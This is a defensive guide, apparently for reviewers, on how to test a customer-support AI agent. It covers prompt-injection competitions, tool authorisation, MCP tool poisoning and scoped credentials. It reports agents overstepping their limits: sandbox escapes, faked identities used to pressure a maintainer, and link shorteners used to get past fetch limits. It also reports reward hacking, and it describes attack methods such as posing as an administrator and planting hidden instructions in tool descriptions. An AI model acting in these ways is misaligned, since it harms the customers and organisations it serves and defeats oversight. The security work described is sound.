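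The conditions favored the attacker in some ways. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real-world attacks occur. But the retailer's risk could be higher in other respects. An attack that did the damage but left a visible trace in the reply usually didn't count as a success, though the retailer would still lose the money. Participants also had only one turn, while a dishonest customer can keep answering the support agent's emails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, includes an example that takes several turns and ends with the assistant disclosing another patient's medical records.

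The models in the competition are now old. Gray Swan has repeated it, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and on 1 December it launched a public tracker of model safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's rates for compromise within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 2.3%, and Anthropic's models were close behind the leaders. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised in 94.3% of cases. The tests differ too much to compare the percentages directly, but Google had the weakest model in the earlier competition, so a buyer shouldn't choose a model on its maker's reputation from a year ago.

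Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. It also does private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, so a reviewer should read its conflict-of-interest policy before relying on the ranking.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports. It notes an exception in which Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Opus 5.5 also had the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the models Anthropic evaluated as agents. Resisting prompt injection and refusing malicious requests from users are separate properties, and the retailer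 needs both if customers talk to the agent directly.

To estimate risk, the reviewer needs more than a comparison with the previous model. The reviewer needs the attack success rate for one attempt, the rate after repeated attempts, the scenarios behind those rates, and the safeguards that were running. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without additional safeguards that it applies in production. A retailer that uses the model through its own harness should ask which of those safeguards it will get.

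None of these rates measures how often someone will attempt an attack. Anthropic told NIST in March that most attackers still made more money from phishing or ransomware than they would from attacking agents, but that it expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable data. The retailer's assumption of 24 hostile tickets a year may therefore become too low even if the model does not change.

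### Why a fixed set of attacks gives false comfort

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and repeat, but it includes only attacks that somebody has already thought of. In January 2025, CAISI showed how much this limitation can matter, using AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich. In AgentDojo, an agent encounters hostile text while carrying out ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments. CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to attack.

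The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI worked with testers from AISI to develop new attacks against this model, using some of the office tasks to write the attacks and others to test them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about a particular deployment.

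The 81% figure is historical and shouldn't go into an estimate for a current model. The gap between 11% and 81% is still instructive because both figures describe the same model, and a reviewer who had stopped at 11% would have called it fairly safe. Dziemian and colleagues give a more recent warning, citing other research in which attackers who adapted to the defence easily got past systems with a reported attack success rate of zero.

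Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Across five harmful tasks, CAISI found that the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each task. Since the model's output varies from run to run, the same text can fail at first and work later, and a support ticket costs nothing to send. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end, so the participants apparently hadn't run out of attacks that worked.

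An average success rate can also obscure the most serious attacks. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was very serious and had a high success rate. Emailing out data in bulk had a low success rate but would do great damage. The reviewer should therefore report a separate attack success rate for each consequential action the support agent can take.

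Public test sets can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 successful attacks from the competition, but chose ones that had worked on an open model, Qwen, and had not transferred to any closed model. This was a responsible way to publish them, but a team that ran the set against a closed model would probably record no successes and might take this as proof of a strong defence. The full benchmark of 2,679 attacks is available for evaluation on request.

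Attackers can also develop attacks on a different model from the one they target. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. If the retailer picks a cheap, weak model, it may be exposed to attacks designed for other models.

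Fixed sets of attacks are still useful for comparing two versions of an agent, because both versions face the same attacks. To estimate what a determined attacker could do, the retailer needs testers who can see the agent's responses, change their approach and try again.

### Actions that nobody requested

Models can also take harmful actions when no hostile text is present. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times in simulated networks, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

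AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The task was to break into something. The 10 runs out of 122 therefore can't be used to predict how often a support agent will misbehave in deployment.

The overall figure also combines models with very different results. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The figure for Mythos 5 is itself hard to interpret, because most of its actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

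AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the live internet except for downloading tools. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the permitted scope. This error can't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed. AISI also doesn't know when the agent recognised that its actions affected the real world. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic itself called the model's behaviour severe.

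An impossible task is the factor most likely to occur in customer support. The retailer might instruct the agent to resolve every ticket while its policy forbids the only resolution a customer will accept. The agent could then try to get around the policy, such as by splitting a $300 refund into three. A reviewer can set up this conflict and observe what the agent does.

Other cases came from both tests and everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered this in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behaviour, with minimal real-world impact. Claude submitted a sensitive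 form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic found these cases in its own review and named no organisations, so the number of cases doesn't show how common they are. The link-shortening case is still useful to a reviewer because it involved an ordinary tool and a limit that somebody presumably expected to work.

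Behaviour of this kind can change a good deal between versions. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
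|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A finding about Mythos 5 would therefore be badly out of date for Mythos 5.2. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was in a test than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

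Gray Swan's tracker measures reward hacking, a less dramatic form of overreach in which a model gets a good score without doing the task. iAfrica reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the retailer judges its agent by the number of tickets closed, the agent could close tickets without solving them. This would make the retailer's performance figures look excellent without benefiting any attacker.

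### A model upgrade that changed what an agent did

A model upgrade can also introduce new behaviour into a deployment that people think is unchanged. Anthropic's incident-response agent had never asked another agent for a code fix before its model was upgraded in November 2025. The upgrade did not change the agent's tools, permissions or prompts.

Clinton says his team later found in the model's reasoning logs that the agent had considered repairing the fault itself, because it had finished its assigned work and the responsible engineer had not yet arrived. It had no access to the code, but it could reach the second agent by posting in Slack. Clinton thinks the worst possible result was a proposed change containing a line from a production log.

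The existing limits contained the new behaviour, but one of them applied to the second agent. The first agent's permission to post Slack messages was enough to get the second agent to change code, and only human review of that code kept the change from going straight into production. A reviewer who looked only at the first agent's list of tools would have missed this route both before and after the upgrade.

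Anthropic has since made this kind of exchange, which nobody had requested in November, an approved and regular part of its incident work, with people monitoring it. Whether an unrequested action counts as overreach depends on what the organisation has authorised, so the reviewer needs this in writing before the tests begin. Otherwise the project team can excuse any surprising result as initiative.

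This is a single case, reported by the company that sells the model, but it is still good evidence that a model upgrade can extend what an agent does in practice without any change to its permissions.

### What to test and record

The reviewer should run these tests on a copy of the support agent with invented customers and a payment service that moves no real money. To test for injection, testers write hostile text into every place outsiders can reach, including old order notes, and try to cause each consequential effect in turn. They should be free to revise an attack after seeing the agent's response. CAISI's 25 attempts per attack is a reasonable starting point, though an attack that succeeds a few per cent of the time could easily fail 25 times in a row.

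The tests without an attacker need different scenarios. The reviewer could give the agent a complaint that the policy doesn't allow it to resolve, an ambiguous instruction, a refund tool that keeps returning errors, or a neighbouring agent that has permissions it lacks. The reviewer should run each scenario many times. A correct outcome might be that the agent stops and passes the ticket to an employee.

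In both kinds of test, the log should show the tool call the model requested and how the other systems responded. If the model requests 200 improper refunds and the payment service rejects them all, the model has still failed, even though the enforced limit worked. A report that recorded only "no money lost" would hide that failure, and the retailer would discover it only when someone raised the limit and improper refunds went through. The agent's final reply can't replace the log, because successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition usually left no sign in the reply.

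A result means little without the conditions that produced it:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, the test date and any model that the provider may substitute | Results can differ greatly between versions with similar names |
| The safeguards, reasoning mode, prompt, harness version and tools | Gray Swan's competition ran most models with extended reasoning off, so its rates may not fit an agent that uses it |
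| Who wrote the attacks, what they knew and how long they had | A downloaded set and a week of skilled work can give very different results |
| The number of attempts per attack, and whether testers could revise between them | A rate for one attempt understates a persistent attacker |
| What counted as success | A requested refund, a completed refund and a concealed refund are three different results |
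| Failures as well as successes, for each effect | Without the total number of attempts, nobody can calculate a rate |

A product's name does not always identify the model that responds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When Fable blocks a request in one of those areas, Anthropic serves a response from an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, according to Help Net Security. A customer's ticket about a hacked account might conceivably trigger this switch, and the reply would come from a model the reviewer never tested. The retailer should ask its provider when this can happen and whether the logs will record it.

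Before any upgrade, the retailer should run the same tests on the old and new versions and add attacks written for the new one. It can do this only if the provider lets customers stay on a fixed version for a while. If the provider can replace the model without notice, the test results may stop applying before the retailer learns of the change. The risk owner should understand this before accepting the results.

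## Tools: what the agent can do and who can change it

Whichever version of the model is running, other software has to carry out its requests to issue refunds, so the reviewer should test that software next.

### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose the support agent reads a complaint about a broken lamp and requests a refund of $80 on order 4417. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe a harness that would handle such a request in roughly these steps:

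| Step | What happens | Control that can sit here |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model outputs the tool's name and arguments: order 4417, $80 and a note | Training and instructions, which only make a bad request less likely |
| Argument check | The harness checks that the tool exists and the arguments have the right form | Rejection of unknown tools, negative amounts and missing order numbers |
| Authorisation | The harness allows the call, denies it or asks a person | Rules about the tool, its arguments and earlier calls |
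| Execution | The tool sends the request to the payment service | The service's own limits, such as one refund per order |
| Return | The result enters the model's context and the log | Removal of card numbers, and a record of the decision and the outcome |

A correctly formatted request can still be wrong. For example, order 4417 may belong to a different customer, and the only way to find out is to check the request against the ticket or the order database.

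Jin and colleagues separate registering a tool, which makes it visible to the model, from authorising a particular call. Their harness rejects malformed calls and unknown tools, then checks its rules in order and applies the first that matches. If none matches, the harness allows the call unless someone has marked the tool as needing confirmation. An agent could therefore use a new refund tool before anyone has written a rule for it. A broad rule such as "allow everything from the payment service" could also override a stricter one further down the list. For tools with consequential effects, it is safer to refuse any call that no rule explicitly allows.

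OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The payment service is the best place for the refund limit because every refund has to pass through it, whichever program sends the request.

A control further from the agent covers only the traffic that reaches it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. A gateway, which is a checkpoint between the harness and its tools, can read the full arguments of the calls that pass through it. It misses network connections that a script opens itself and calls to a tool server that the harness starts as a local program. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect nearly all of this activity but not its content, so it could record a connection to the payment service but not who received the money. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the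 15 paths and worked out the rest from the designs, so their list is most useful for finding paths to test.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that, even when the harness authorises a request correctly, they can't guarantee how an outside service will handle it. For example, a payment service might treat a retry after a timeout as a second refund.

### Approving a service is not approving every action

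A connection that lets the agent issue refunds through a payment service might also let it export transactions or change the bank account that receives the retailer's income. OpenAI makes the same point about a ticket system, where searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering the service carry different risks. It recommends keeping an inventory of approved capabilities and the expected effect of each. The retailer's inventory should therefore list "refund an order to the original card" rather than "payment service".

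An agent can use an approved tool with the wrong arguments. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks her agent to return $1,500 to Bob. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note in which Eve instructs it to send $1,500 to her instead. Both payments use the same tool and the same amount, so a rule based only on the tool would allow or block both.

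The retailer can often solve this by not letting the model supply the argument. The refund tool could accept only an order number, and the payment service would look up the card and the amount paid. A hostile ticket might still trigger an undeserved refund, but the money would go back to whoever paid for the order. An honest customer whose old card has expired would have to wait for an employee. The lookup tool could similarly take the customer's identity from the ticket system instead of from the model.

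### Command shells and NVIDIA's four failures

A command shell is a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. Developers like it because it can replace dozens of separate tools, but it makes a list of narrow permissions misleading. Suppose the support agent is allowed to look up an order, send a reply, issue a refund, and run a command. The last permission lets the agent write a script that contacts the database or the payment service directly, bypassing any limits that exist only in the first three tools.

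A list of permitted commands gives limited protection. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) explains that ordinary development commands such as "pytest" and "npm install" can run code an attacker supplies. The "pytest" command runs test files, which the agent may have just written, and "npm install" can run code from the package it installs. Tools that only write files can also lead to code execution, because another program may later run text that an attacker got the agent to put in a start-up file. NVIDIA therefore recommends avoiding command-line tools where possible, and the support agent has no obvious need for a shell. NVIDIA also recommends having the operating system block writes outside a workspace that holds no executable files.

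NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, assessed agents over six months and kept finding four failures:

- **No access control on the agent itself.** Several agents held individual users' credentials but were open to any authorised user on the internal network.
- **Tools that allow arbitrary code execution.** Testers sometimes needed only to ask the agent to write and run a script.
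- **No limits on outgoing network connections.** Attackers could send data out or control the agent's computer directly.
- **Secrets in plain text.** The agent could read passwords and keys, and testers sometimes got it to repeat them in the chat.

The testers often got past the model by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent responded by writing and running a program that gave them remote control of its environment. In other cases they built up to a request over several messages, or hid the attack in an ordinary package installation. Instructions in the prompt and a second model acting as judge did not close any of the four gaps.

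NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it assessed or how many had each failure, so a reviewer can't use its findings to estimate how likely each failure is. It also recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, among others. A reviewer can still check directly for all four failures without knowing how common they are elsewhere.

NVIDIA ranks access control on the agent first among its recommended controls. The retailer can only partly apply this control, because anyone can write a support ticket. It can restrict who may change the agent's instructions or talk to it through an internal channel, but it has to rely more heavily on limits around the tools.

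### Tools in combination

An agent with both customer lookup and email can disclose a customer's record, although neither tool can do so alone. The agent can read the private data through customer lookup and then email it outside the company.

Suppose the retailer also wants to add two tools, one for changing a customer's contact details and one for searching the web. The five tools make ten pairs, and at least these five need attention:

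| Pair | What they make possible together | Limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup and email | Sending other customers' records to a stranger | Take both the record and the recipient from the ticket |
| Lookup and refund | Putting a customer's address in a refund note that someone else reads | Use fixed wording for notes |
| Lookup and web search | Putting private data in a search query, which leaves the company | Block searches once the agent has read a customer record |
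| Contact change and email | Replacing a customer's address with the attacker's, then sending mail to the "address on file" | Require the customer to log in and change it |
| Refund and email | Refunding a customer, then asking them to "return" the money to an attacker's account | Use fixed templates for messages about payments |

The fourth pair is easy to miss. An agent that may send email only to the address on file can get around that rule if it gains a tool that can change that address.

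The retailer can't just forbid using lookup and email together, since nearly every useful reply needs both. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) shows how to check such rules before deployment. Its analyser checked all 28 pairs of eight capabilities in a customer-service policy and found six prohibited pairs. None of the permitted pairs combined access to sensitive data with external communication. The analyser also found that the agent could never use its tool for deleting a customer, because two rules contradicted each other. That mistake made the system safer, but a similar conflict could block refunds.

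Checking every pair of tools becomes laborious as their number grows, because 40 tools make 780 pairs. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) covers 12,230 tools, of which 8.7% had at least one capability that an attacker could exploit. Most of these covered only one stage of an attack, but tools from different servers could supply the missing stages. A reviewer can therefore narrow the search by marking which tools take in outside text, read private data or send something out, then looking for sequences that join all three. Looking only for tools that are dangerous on their own would miss many of these sequences.

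### Connectors that change after approval

Connectors often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for offering tools to agents. An MCP server gives the harness a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each. The harness passes this list to the model, which uses it to choose which tools to call.

The description is therefore another piece of text in the model's context, written by whoever controls the server. In **tool poisoning**, an attacker hides instructions in the description. A delivery-tracking tool's description might direct the agent to copy the customer's full record into a "reference" field, and the agent could follow this even if every ticket were harmless. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tool-poisoning findings on 47 of 414 internet-facing servers audited in July. The researchers audited servers they could discover and test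 from outside, so the share may be different for the connectors companies buy.

A harmless server can also pass its security review and then change its descriptions or behaviour. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull". According to the catalogue, MCP clients as of March did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

Most tool changes are probably maintenance. In the servers that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%. If a retailer alerts an employee to every change, the alerts may soon go unread. It would be better to sort changes by effect, so that spelling corrections pass quickly and new write actions get closer review.

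OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain a write action after an update. For example, the retailer approves a courier's connector in March because it can only check delivery status, and in June the courier adds a tool for redirecting parcels. If the harness accepts every tool the server lists and the retailer's courier account already permits redirection, a hostile ticket could now send another customer's parcel to a new address, even though the retailer has changed nothing. OpenAI recommends blocking newly exposed actions until the capability's owner has reviewed them.

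The harness can enforce this by storing a digital fingerprint of each approved tool definition and refusing any tool whose fingerprint no longer matches. This check catches a changed description or a new argument, but not new code behind an unchanged definition, which *MCP-38* also lists as a threat. The retailer can lock the code version of a connector on its own server, but not of one that the courier runs. For the courier's connector, the retailer also needs an account that cannot redirect parcels, whatever the connector requests.

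Safety labels on tools are a weak safeguard. MCP lets a server add optional labels, called annotations, for example to mark a tool as read-only. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of tools lacked the safety annotations. A harness that allows tools without annotations by default would let many of these through. When a tool does have annotations, they are only the server operator's claims.

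The potential harm from a changed connector is also growing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 public tools in which the share of usage going to tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### What a code scanner can find

Some of these weaknesses are visible in the code and configuration files. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that detects tool functions that pass outside text to dangerous operations, prompts that mix user text into system instructions, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. The scanner also checks MCP configuration files for problems such as overly broad file access and changes from a baseline. A separate command connects to a running MCP server and checks its tool descriptions for poisoning without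 executing any tool.

Zhang and colleagues tested their scanner, Agent Audit, on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general code scanner, found 10 and raised no false alarms. The comparison is good evidence that general scanners miss problems specific to agents. But Zhang and colleagues also built the benchmark, and 22 samples are too few to suggest that Agent Audit would find 95% of the flaws in a retailer's code.

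Agent Audit traces data only within a single function, so it may miss the connection when one function reads a ticket and passes the text to another that builds a database command. It works mainly on Python, and it doesn't test how the agent responds to an attack. More importantly for the support agent, well-written code can still give the agent too much authority. A lookup function that safely retrieves any of the 50,000 records could pass a scan without a warning, so a review should test what each tool permits even when the scan is clean.

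### Authorising each call

Researchers have built systems that check every tool call while the agent runs. In AgentCap, the model must declare a purpose for each call, and software outside the model issues a short-lived permission only if seven conditions hold. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's banking policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one payment and requires the agent to have checked the balance first. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, not only in text the agent read along the way.

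Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested this on AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI also used, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, without and with AgentCap | 45.63% → 5.09% | 33.23% → 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 73.61% → 74.88% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | Down 3.1 points | Down 7.2 points |

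These results are good and the drawbacks moderate, though each result comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the policies using the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, then froze them before the tests, whereas a retailer has to write its rules before seeing the tickets they will apply to. The benchmark's attacks also weren't designed to get around these policies, and CAISI's new attacks on the same framework showed how much that can matter.

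In AgentDojo, an honest user sets the task and the attacker writes in the data, whereas the retailer's support agent takes its task from a ticket that the attacker may have written. A system that accepts any recipient the "user" names would therefore accept the attacker's card. The retailer would have to use its order records as the trusted source instead.

The review should check AgentCap's trust score separately. Each denied call lowers an agent's score, and with the default settings one denial takes it from 0.8 to 0.56. The banking policy requires 0.8 for a payment, so the agent would need about 79 normal calls to regain that permission. If a single agent handled every ticket, one hostile customer could trigger a denial and stop refunds for everyone else until the score recovered.

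Stricter systems can block more legitimate tasks. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of permitted payees cut completion of ordinary banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, though the test had only 20 cases per condition. With one model, across AgentDojo and a set of more open-ended tasks, MetaPermit reduced attack success from 26.49% to zero, but task completion fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. On the shopping tasks, which are perhaps closest to the retailer's work, completion fell from 45.11% to 9.33%.

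MetaPermit also shows why a reviewer should ask what a "fixed policy" depends on. Its rules are fixed and sit outside the agent's model, but they act on a language model's judgements, such as whether a call's arguments fit the user's request, and those judgements can vary between runs. When Ma and colleagues submitted 50 queries 20 times each, only 42% of the queries got the same decision in all 20 runs.

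### Harmful use of a permitted action

A system that checks tool calls against a policy cannot stop a harmful action that the policy allows. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into such checks, gives two examples from AgentDojo. In one, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the written policy did not forbid. In the other, from the banking tests, attackers diverted payments to payees the user already knew.

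AgentCap's remaining failures with GPT-4o included attacks through tool arguments that the policy had left unprotected, and attacks that aimed only to change the agent's written reply. The support agent could likewise use the correct tool to message the correct customer but include a fraudster's phone number in the text.

A customer may claim that the lamp arrived broken when it didn't. Better tool authorisation won't detect the lie, because the order is real, the refund is under $100, and the money goes to the original card. The retailer can limit the loss by allowing one refund per order and capping the monthly total, and count the rest as residual risk. If each of the year's 24 hostile tickets led to a $100 refund, the retailer would lose $2,400.

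### What to test

These tests can use the same copy of the support agent, and the same kind of log, as the tests of the model.

- **Compare the live tools with the inventory.** Get the current list from the running harness and every connected server, since the documentation may be out of date. Each tool should have an owner and a stated effect.
- **Call the tools without the model.** Request another customer's record, a refund on someone else's order and a second refund on the same order. Also call an action that no rule mentions. The harness or the service should refuse all of them.
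- **Try to go round the checkpoint.** If the agent can run code or start local programs, use those routes to reach the same services, and see whether the limits still apply.
- **Follow a marked record.** Put a unique phrase in an invented customer's file, then try to get it out through email, refund notes, searches and every other output. Repeat the test after the permission to read the file has expired, because the data may still be in the context.
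- **Change a test connector.** Alter a description, add a write action, and change the code behind an unchanged definition. The harness should block the first two until someone reviews them. For the third, check that the account's permissions still limit the damage.
- **Switch off one tool.** Find out whether staff can disable refunds quickly without stopping the whole agent, and whether refunds already in progress continue.
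- **Run ordinary tickets.** Measure how many honest requests the controls block. If the number is high, employees may start approving exceptions without looking at them.
- **Cause harm within the rules.** Submit false but plausible complaints that satisfy every check, and record the largest loss the agent can cause before a limit stops it.

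## Credentials: whose authority the agent carries

When the support agent requests a refund, the payment service receives the request with a credential, such as a key or token. The service has no access to the ticket or the model's reasons. If the credential is valid and the amount is within the limit, the service pays. The reviewer therefore needs to know whose authority the credential carries and what else someone could do with it.

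### Three ways to give an agent access

An agent can have its own account, act under a user's identity, or use a key that several programs share.

| Arrangement | Who is accountable | What a hijacked agent can reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own service identity | The agent's named owner | Everything the account permits, for every customer | The agent, but not the person behind the request unless the harness adds a name |
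| A user's delegated identity | The user in principle, though this is unclear if the user isn't watching | Whatever access the user passed on, which may be all of it | The user alone, or both user and agent if the token names both |
| A shared key | Often nobody in particular | Everything that any program using the key needs | The key, but not which program used it |

The support agent now has its own account on the customer database, which can read all 50,000 records. Giving the agent only the access of the customer who opened the ticket would be much safer, because a hostile ticket could then expose only one record. The customer would have to log in before opening the ticket, so this wouldn't work for emailed tickets, where an attacker can forge the sender's address. The agent could still answer general questions by email and ask the customer to log in before it looks up an order.

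Delegation from an employee can give an agent more access than it needs. A support manager's account, for example, may open staff files and supplier contracts. Clinton considers accountability clear when an agent has a single-purpose account, or when an employee at the keyboard uses it under their own credentials, but ambiguous when the agent carries a person's identity into systems that person isn't watching. In an extreme case, NVIDIA found agents that held one user's credentials but were open to the whole internal network, so the log would probably name the wrong employee. NVIDIA recommends matching the agent's permissions to those of whoever is using it.

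A shared key is the worst of these arrangements for an investigator. It is also hard to revoke, because revoking it breaks every program that uses it. Shared keys are still common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the most common ways for agents to authenticate were static keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts.

Companies also disagree about who should answer for an agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) covers a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms by 1Password, which sells password and credential management. Respondents gave widely varying answers about who is held accountable when an agent causes harm, and 65% thought it should be someone other than the person now held accountable. Another 5% named the agent itself. The retailer should decide who is accountable before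 it issues the credential, since an agent can't answer for a loss.

### The confused deputy

In the procurement case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, the organisation gives its agent broad access to avoid delays and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then use carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

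A **confused deputy** is a program with high privileges that someone without those privileges induces to use them. An agent can become one when the financial system checks that the agent may approve payments, but nothing checks whether the person behind the request may do so.

The same gap can exist between two agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the identity-security company Token Security, gives the example of a ticket from someone who claims to be locked out of an administrator account. An intake agent copies the account number from the ticket and passes it to a second agent, which can reset anyone's credentials. The first agent leaves it to a later step to check the sender's right to the account, and the second accepts the request because it came from inside the company. The ticket contains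 no hidden instructions, so even a model that fully resisted prompt injection could hand over the account.

The retailer can close this gap by passing the customer's verified identity with each request and having the final service check it. But this does not help if the user has broad access. Suppose a manager asks the agent to summarise a hostile ticket, and the ticket induces the agent to export the customer table. The database would check the manager's rights and allow the export. The retailer therefore also needs to limit the agent's authority to the current task.

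### A safer design, step by step

OpenAI recommends issuing credentials for each task instead of giving the agent standing access. For the $80 refund on order 4417, such a design could work as follows:

1. **Create the task.** The customer logs in and opens a ticket. Software outside the model creates a task token, a signed record that names the customer, the purpose and the agent's runtime, meaning the particular running copy of the agent.
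2. **Verify the runtime.** The agent's server proves its identity through the cloud platform that hosts it, so it needs no stored password. If the token service checks this proof every time, a copied task token is useless on another machine.
3. **Exchange the token.** The harness presents the task token to the token service and asks for access to the payment service. The token service checks the request against the retailer's policy and issues a narrower token, perhaps one that works only at the payment service, only for order 4417 and only for five minutes.
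4. **Keep the secret outside.** The new token goes to a proxy, a program between the agent and the payment service. The harness sends the refund request without a secret, and the proxy attaches the token on the way.
5. **Check at the destination.** The payment service confirms that the token is genuine, current and meant for this refund. It then applies its own limits.
6. **End the task.** The temporary authority expires. A request for a second refund needs a new grant.

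Some services can't support such narrow tokens. If the payment service offers only a general permission to issue refunds, the proxy itself has to limit refunds to the specified order, and anyone who bypasses the proxy also bypasses that limit.

According to Clinton, a proxy adds the credentials for connectors in remote sessions of Claude Cowork, and the tokens never enter the sandbox. This matters because an agent may reveal any secret it can read. Programmers often put keys in environment variables, settings that a running program can read, but an agent with a command shell can print them. NVIDIA's testers got secrets through the chat even when network controls blocked more direct routes. They gave the agent ordinary-looking work that produced errors and gradually persuaded it that the secrets were the cause.

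Losing a single key can be expensive. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a case from METR, an AI research organisation. An attacker found an exposed agent dashboard, prompted the agent to reveal its key to a model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the credits used at about $600,000. If a proxy had held the key, the agent could not have revealed it, though the attacker could still have run up charges through the dashboard.

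The standards for this design are unfinished. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using existing standards, such as OAuth, rather than new protocols. OAuth lets one application use another on someone's behalf without their password. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group adopted the draft, and a newer draft had replaced it by September 2026. A vendor that claims to follow "the standard for agent identity" should therefore say which document it means.

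### What can still go wrong

An agent can misuse its authority without seeing the secret, because the proxy attaches the token to any request that fits its rules. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, on an internal assistant that managed code repositories. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a token for an outside repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal code and pushed it there. Hiding the assistant's own credentials would not have prevented this, because the testers did not need to steal them. Limiting the assistant to the one repository its task required would have reduced the loss.

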